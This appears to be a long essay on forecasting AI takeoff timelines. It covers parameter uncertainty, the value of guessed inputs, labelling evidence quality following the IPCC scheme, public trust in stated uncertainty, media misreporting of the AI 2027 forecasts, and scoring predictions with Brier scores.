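| Conditions | a | b | Typical error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the data | 1 | 0.01 | About 2% |
| Very different from the data | 1 | 1 | A factor of 2.7 |

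The parameters are equally uncertain in both rows, but the error grows because the prediction now depends on a combination of them that the data did not determine. In the law of motion, the data constrain the ratio λ/β tightly (it is "stiff") but the size of λ only loosely (it is "sloppy"). The uncertainty about the size of λ matters once AI multiplies the research workforce.

When researchers fit all of a sloppy model's parameters together to plenty of data on the system's overall behaviour, errors in the parameters cancel out. Sethna and colleagues argue that this can give better predictions than measuring parameters one at a time, because one badly measured parameter may ruin the result. Forethought estimated its takeoff model's parameters separately, so nothing makes an error in r offset an error in the initial speed-up.

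The AI Futures Project came closer to fitting its parameters jointly when it filtered its simulations in November. But it filtered them by a single figure, which constrains only one combination of parameters, so a simulation with better research taste and less help from coding can still match it. A trial in which some teams could use AI only for coding would help separate the two effects, though it might leave most of the model's other parameters as uncertain as before.

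### Is a made-up number better than none?

All these methods start with numbers, and many of the numbers in takeoff models are guesses. Scott Alexander defended such guesses on the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013. In a well-known problem, 1 per cent of women screened have breast cancer, and a test detects 80 per cent of cancers but gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8 per cent chance of having cancer, yet most doctors say about 80 per cent. A doctor who had forgotten how common the disease is and guessed 3 per cent would calculate 20 per cent, which is wrong but much closer than the intuitive answer.

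The example works because Bayes' theorem is certainly the right formula and the doctor has to guess only one input. In a takeoff model, the formula is uncertain too. A commenter added that multiplying ten or twenty guesses can compound their errors so much that guessing the answer directly would have been better. Another thought that anyone who makes up numbers should also test how the answer changes when those numbers change, since a tiny difference can reverse a decision near a threshold. This applies to takeoff models when r is close to 1. Alexander agreed that testing was better than not testing, and recommended looking at both the calculation and intuition because they tend to go wrong in different ways.

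Yudkowsky gives nearly the opposite advice in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences: "Numbers should come from numbers." He criticises a speaker who argued against switching on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety analysis was wrong and, if it was, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machine would destroy the world. Yudkowsky accepted that the analysis might be wrong but objected to the numbers. He thought they made a vague worry seem too authoritative. They also made it seem that another physics paper might reduce the risk, although the speaker could have made the same argument against any paper. He would rather have debated whether to ban every physics experiment whose safety nobody can prove with certainty.

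The two disagree less than their advice suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that a number with any numerical basis is probably better than a vague feeling, and a doctor who roughly remembers a disease's prevalence has such a basis. His complaint about the physics paper suggests testing each input to a takeoff model by asking whether any realistic observation would change it. A new trial would change an estimate of coding uplift. It is much harder to name an observation that would change Forethought's factor of 3 to 30 for better learning algorithms, so that estimate should carry less weight even though it looks just as precise.

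Karnofsky's later essay for the charity evaluator GiveWell, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), is about how much influence a chain of such numbers should have. Sequence thinking puts a best guess for every step into one model and accepts the result. Cluster thinking compares several perspectives and limits the influence of any that is very uncertain, however dramatic its conclusion. Karnofsky's main worry about long chains is that one missing or badly wrong step can ruin the answer. He cites an argument for having one's body frozen after death that relies on ten propositions, each given a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If the correct probability for just one is 1 in 100,000, the conclusion fails.

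Suppose a detailed takeoff model gives an 80 per cent chance of some milestone by a certain date, and simpler methods give 20 per cent. If the forecaster gives the detailed model only a quarter of the weight, the combined chance is 35 per cent. Raising the model's answer to 99 per cent would increase the combined chance only to about 40 per cent. To have more influence on the forecast, the model's builders would need to make it reliable enough to deserve a larger weight.

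Cluster thinking favours expert opinion and past patterns, which may be poor guides to something new. Karnofsky admits that he first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including some about global catastrophic risks, because he underestimated the work behind them. He also thinks sequence thinking is often necessary for the deep understanding that allows good predictions in radically unfamiliar situations. He mostly uses sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

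Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* notes that the theorems behind Bayesian decision-making require people only to act as if they had probabilities, not to write them down. The case for explicit numbers is therefore practical. Other people can check them, as they did in the dispute over the rigour of Forethought's model.

This approach suits takeoff models if forecasters can judge how much weight a model deserves. Karnofsky calls a conclusion robust if it would stay much the same after someone improved the model. Forethought's three-year result barely changed in Davidson's rerun, so by that standard it deserves more weight than Forethought's ten-year result or the original AI 2027 median, although nobody has yet tested the three-year result against an actual takeoff.

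## How to report a forecast built on guesses

Almost no one who reads a takeoff forecast will rerun the model. Readers can therefore give the forecast the right weight only if its authors show which inputs are observations, which are guesses, and how much the forecast changes when each input changes.

### Labelling the inputs

Most inputs can be labelled measured, adjusted or guessed. A measured input is an observed value. An adjusted input starts from a measurement, which the forecaster changes by judgement to fit a different quantity. A guessed input is not based on a measurement. The table applies these labels to Kokotajlo's one-line uplift formula from August 2026, which gives May 2028 for an Automated Coder. Each row changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

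| Input | Value used | Label | Alternatives | New date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift now | 2x | Adjusted, from a trial and a staff survey | 1.04x or 4x | April 2030 or September 2027 |
| Doubling time of the extra speed | 5 months | Adjusted, from staff surveys | 2 or 14 months | Spring 2027 or mid-2031 |
| Uplift of an Automated Coder | 20x | Guessed | 32x | September 2028 |
| Shape of the curve | Exponential | Assumed | Each doubling takes 10% less time, or a straight line at today's rate | February 2028 or mid-2037 |

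Every input is at least partly a guess, which readers can easily miss when the inputs appear in a formula with a logarithm. The shape of the curve can also matter more than any of the numbers. The forecast depends on ruling out a straight line, which may be unlikely, but a reader who sees only the three numerical inputs won't know about that assumption.

There is some evidence that labelling the quality of evidence changes how much people trust a claim. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised trials with 2,140 Americans, who saw a graphic about eye protection and COVID-19. In the first trial, people rated the information's trustworthiness 4.11 out of 7 when the evidence was labelled low quality and 4.74 when it was labelled high quality. People who saw no label responded much like those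 who saw "high", and trusted the information more than those who saw "low". A forecaster who doesn't label weak evidence therefore probably gets more trust than the evidence deserves.

Schneider and colleagues labelled a single claim, but a forecast may have a dozen inputs. Readers may skip that many labels, so the conclusion needs one too. If some of the evidence is secret, forecasters should state in the label which findings depend on it, as METR did for the material that Anthropic redacted.

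### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a tested vocabulary for reporting uncertainty. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) separates the quality of the evidence from the probability of the outcome.

Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Where they can, they combine these ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. They express probability on a separate scale, where "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "about as likely as not" means 33 to 66 per cent, and "unlikely" means at most 33 per cent. If they give a probability without a confidence level, they imply that confidence is high or very high. When agreement is low and evidence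 is limited, they report only those two ratings.

If one finding depends on another, each gets its own rating. Separate ratings are useful for the November 2026 forecast, where Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher "will likely arrive" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their most influential evidence was METR's report, so the claim has two parts. The ratings below are one reasonable reading of the public evidence.

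| Part of the claim | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast | Medium: METR had access to internal data, but AI's share is a guess | Low: rival explanations put AI's contribution much lower |
| If so, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 | Limited: nobody has measured how far AI's research taste is from that of the best human teams | Medium: most methods give 2027, but they share data |

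Neither part has robust evidence or high agreement, so an IPCC author who wrote "likely" here would have to add that confidence was low. A version closer to the guidance would be, "If AI is already speeding up progress by about 1.7 times (medium evidence, low agreement), and nobody deliberately slows development, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 (limited evidence, medium agreement)."

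That sentence is more honest about the evidence but less useful to someone making plans, and nobody could score it. Takeoff forecasters should depart from the IPCC by keeping the probability and printing the evidence rating next to it, since the number alone can be ambiguous. The team's range of 35 to 65 per cent for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 is almost exactly the range the IPCC calls "about as likely as not". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against using that phrase to express a lack of knowledge, because giving even odds is different from saying "we don't know".

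They also advise authors to be only as precise as their knowledge allows. Authors who know the least about a quantity describe what drives it. As they learn more, they can give its direction, then an order of magnitude, a range, a probability and finally a full distribution. Forethought's distance to the limits of software should be stated no more precisely than an order of magnitude. For r, which could be above or below 1, authors following the guidance would explain what would put it above 1 and what would put it below.

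Forecasters should round dates that depend on guesses. The filtered November model gave February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but adding one more plausible condition moved the date later, so naming a month suggests precision that the model doesn't have. Forecasters should round only at the end of a calculation, and never across a threshold. For example, rounding an r of 1.2 to 1 would hide whether progress speeds up.

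Groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member write down an estimate before any discussion. The AI Futures Project publishes separate forecasts for each person, which helps. But Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland, so those forecasts aren't fully independent.

### What readers do with stated uncertainty

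Forecasters sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce their readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and some also read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

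| Uncertainty shown | Trust in the number (1 to 7), first experiment | Change in trust in the number, four experiments | Change in trust in the source, four experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.52 | – | – |
| Numerical range | 4.31 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence | 3.51 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations. Ranges reduce trust very little, and sentences about uncertainty reduce it more. The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the main figure noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure about as much as other readers did. The word "estimated" alone had no detectable effect, either on the BBC site or in an earlier experiment.

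This is reassuring for a statistics office, whose figures are usually close to the truth, but less so for takeoff forecasts, because readers ought to trust a figure less when its range is very wide. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range in the second experiment, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people couldn't tell a wide range from a narrow one without more context. Readers might therefore treat Forethought's ninefold range for r much like a range of a few per cent. A forecaster can supply the context by explaining that progress fizzles out at one end of the range and accelerates sharply at the other.

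Those experiments concerned present facts, but *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) describes one about predictions. In it, 1,174 American adults read that the sea would rise about 4 feet in a century. Adding a best case of 1 foot and a worst case of 7 feet raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Half of the participants also read that storm surges could make the impacts worse in unpredictable ways. That statement eliminated the gain and left the share with high trust 4.9 points lower than among people who read only the central estimate.

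Much of the uncertainty in takeoff forecasts is about whether the equations apply at all. Lauren Howe, who led the study, suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming people with the kind nobody can quantify, but this would be bad advice for takeoff forecasts. Forecasters can put some of their doubt about the equations into the numbers, as Halstead did when he lowered his model's probabilities to allow for unknown problems. They still need to say that the size of the adjustment is a guess, even if people trust them somewhat less as a result.

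### When only the headline travels

Careful wording doesn't help people who never see it. In January 2026, AI Futures Project listed errors in articles about its new model by the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror*. Several implied that the team had been confident that a major AI milestone would arrive in 2027. Several also compared the year the team had previously considered most likely with a date from the new model, and treated a date based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

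The most likely year, or mode, can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster sees an 80 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Subtracting his old mode from his new median makes the change look a year longer.

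Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues had already tried to prevent this confusion. In November 2025 they added a note near the top of *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were later. The new model came out the following month, so the note was already there when journalists wrote about the model.

This is one case, and it came to light because the reporting was wrong. It is evidence that reporters may leave out a caveat given in a foreword, but it doesn't show that caveats never work. The team also accepted some blame. It had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently, and its website opened with Lifland's settings, although the page had a note explaining this. It has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* recommends identifying likely misperceptions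 and correcting them in advance, which would have helped here.

The January post also reports each person's final forecast separately from the model's output. Readers need both, because the final forecast can be earlier or later than the model's. Lifland's final date for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his model's, while his date for AI that beats top experts was about a year and a half earlier. Quoting the model's output as his opinion would therefore overstate the length of his expected takeoff by about three years.

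The same team's November update was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title gives no probability and omits a condition that Lifland and colleagues state in the text, that nobody deliberately slows development. This condition can change the probability a great deal. If a milestone has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date, the overall chance is 42 per cent. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know the chance without a slowdown, while someone planning a career needs the overall chance.

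The safest headline is one that stays accurate when quoted alone. For Kokotajlo's August forecast, it could be "If nobody slows AI down, coding will be automated around the end of 2027, and probably between early 2027 and early 2030." This gives a central estimate with a range, the format that reduced trust only slightly in the experiments.

### Why did the forecast change?

A forecast date can move later because AI progress has slowed or because someone has fixed a bug in the model. Readers of the AI 2027 forecasts could easily confuse the two, since most of the 27-month delay in Lifland's modelled date came from corrections. The AI Futures Project did better in April 2026, when it listed the reasons for its new dates.

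Forecasters can separate the causes by running the old and new models on both the old and new data. Suppose the old model gives 2028 on the old data and 2029 on the new data, while the new model gives 2031 and 2032. The new data then account for one year of the four-year change, and the new model for three. If the effects don't add up, publishing all four dates lets readers see that. A change in the question, such as the team's decision in August to assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, needs its own entry.

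### Scoring predictions

A forecaster's record is worth more than any label, but building one requires predictions that somebody can score. A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

The Brier score for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores run from 0, the best, to 1, the worst, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 60 per cent chance expects to score 0.24 by saying so, but 0.33 by exaggerating to 90 per cent.

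A forecast needs a probability, a date and a clearly defined event. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of Anthropic's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50 per cent, while others sound less sure. It adds that outsiders may struggle to judge some kinds of automation, or may have to wait to do so, if the company doesn't release its most powerful AI quickly.

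### How AI 2027's predictions did

*AI 2027* described a single future in detail, so its creators graded its pace instead of its probabilities. A grade of 50 per cent means that events are taking twice as long as in the scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported an overall pace of roughly 65 per cent for the quantitative predictions, while most of the qualitative ones were on pace.

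- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario. OpenAI's stood at that level in October.
- METR's time horizon grew at 104 per cent of the predicted pace, measured against a typical run of the original model. Measured against the faulty curve that the team had shared, the figure was 66 per cent.

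The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, which Lifland and Kokotajlo thought was the better indicator. The individual predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had found the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated", with progress about one month behind. The scenario was only about six months old at that point, so progress had covered about five months of it in six, a pace of about 83 per cent. That is closer to 65 per cent than a one-month delay suggests, and at 83 per cent the scenario's events for the end of 2027 would come more than six months late.

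By July more data had raised the team's grade to about 75 per cent, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. But for the August grade they also dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench Verified, and some old predictions about computing power. Removing expired predictions is reasonable, but it makes the two grades hard to compare. Grading the February data by the August method would show how much of the improvement was real.

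### What the grades can't test

The grades test predictions about the years before takeoff. They show whether the forecasters were roughly right about revenue, computing power, benchmarks and the growth of time horizons, and so whether AI is approaching the start of takeoff on schedule.

They are much less informative about takeoff itself. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo stretched the whole scenario to match the 65 per cent pace, which moved its takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both calculations use progress before takeoff to adjust the scenario's later events, but a late start doesn't imply a slow takeoff.

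Parameters such as λ and the distance to software's limits have almost no effect until AI does most of the research, so models with very different takeoff predictions can score identically in every year before then. People who agree about benchmarks can also disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone may expect AGI late because benchmarks seem a poor guide to it, and that this is a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

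Predictions of how much AI speeds up AI research come closer to testing the feedback loop. In August the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. If the estimate based on METR's report is right, that prediction gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. One bad score on an uncertain measurement isn't enough to reject a model, but it is more relevant to takeoff than a good score for predicting OpenAI's revenue. Forecasters could now publish probabilities for this speedup at six-month intervals, along with the method for measuring it.
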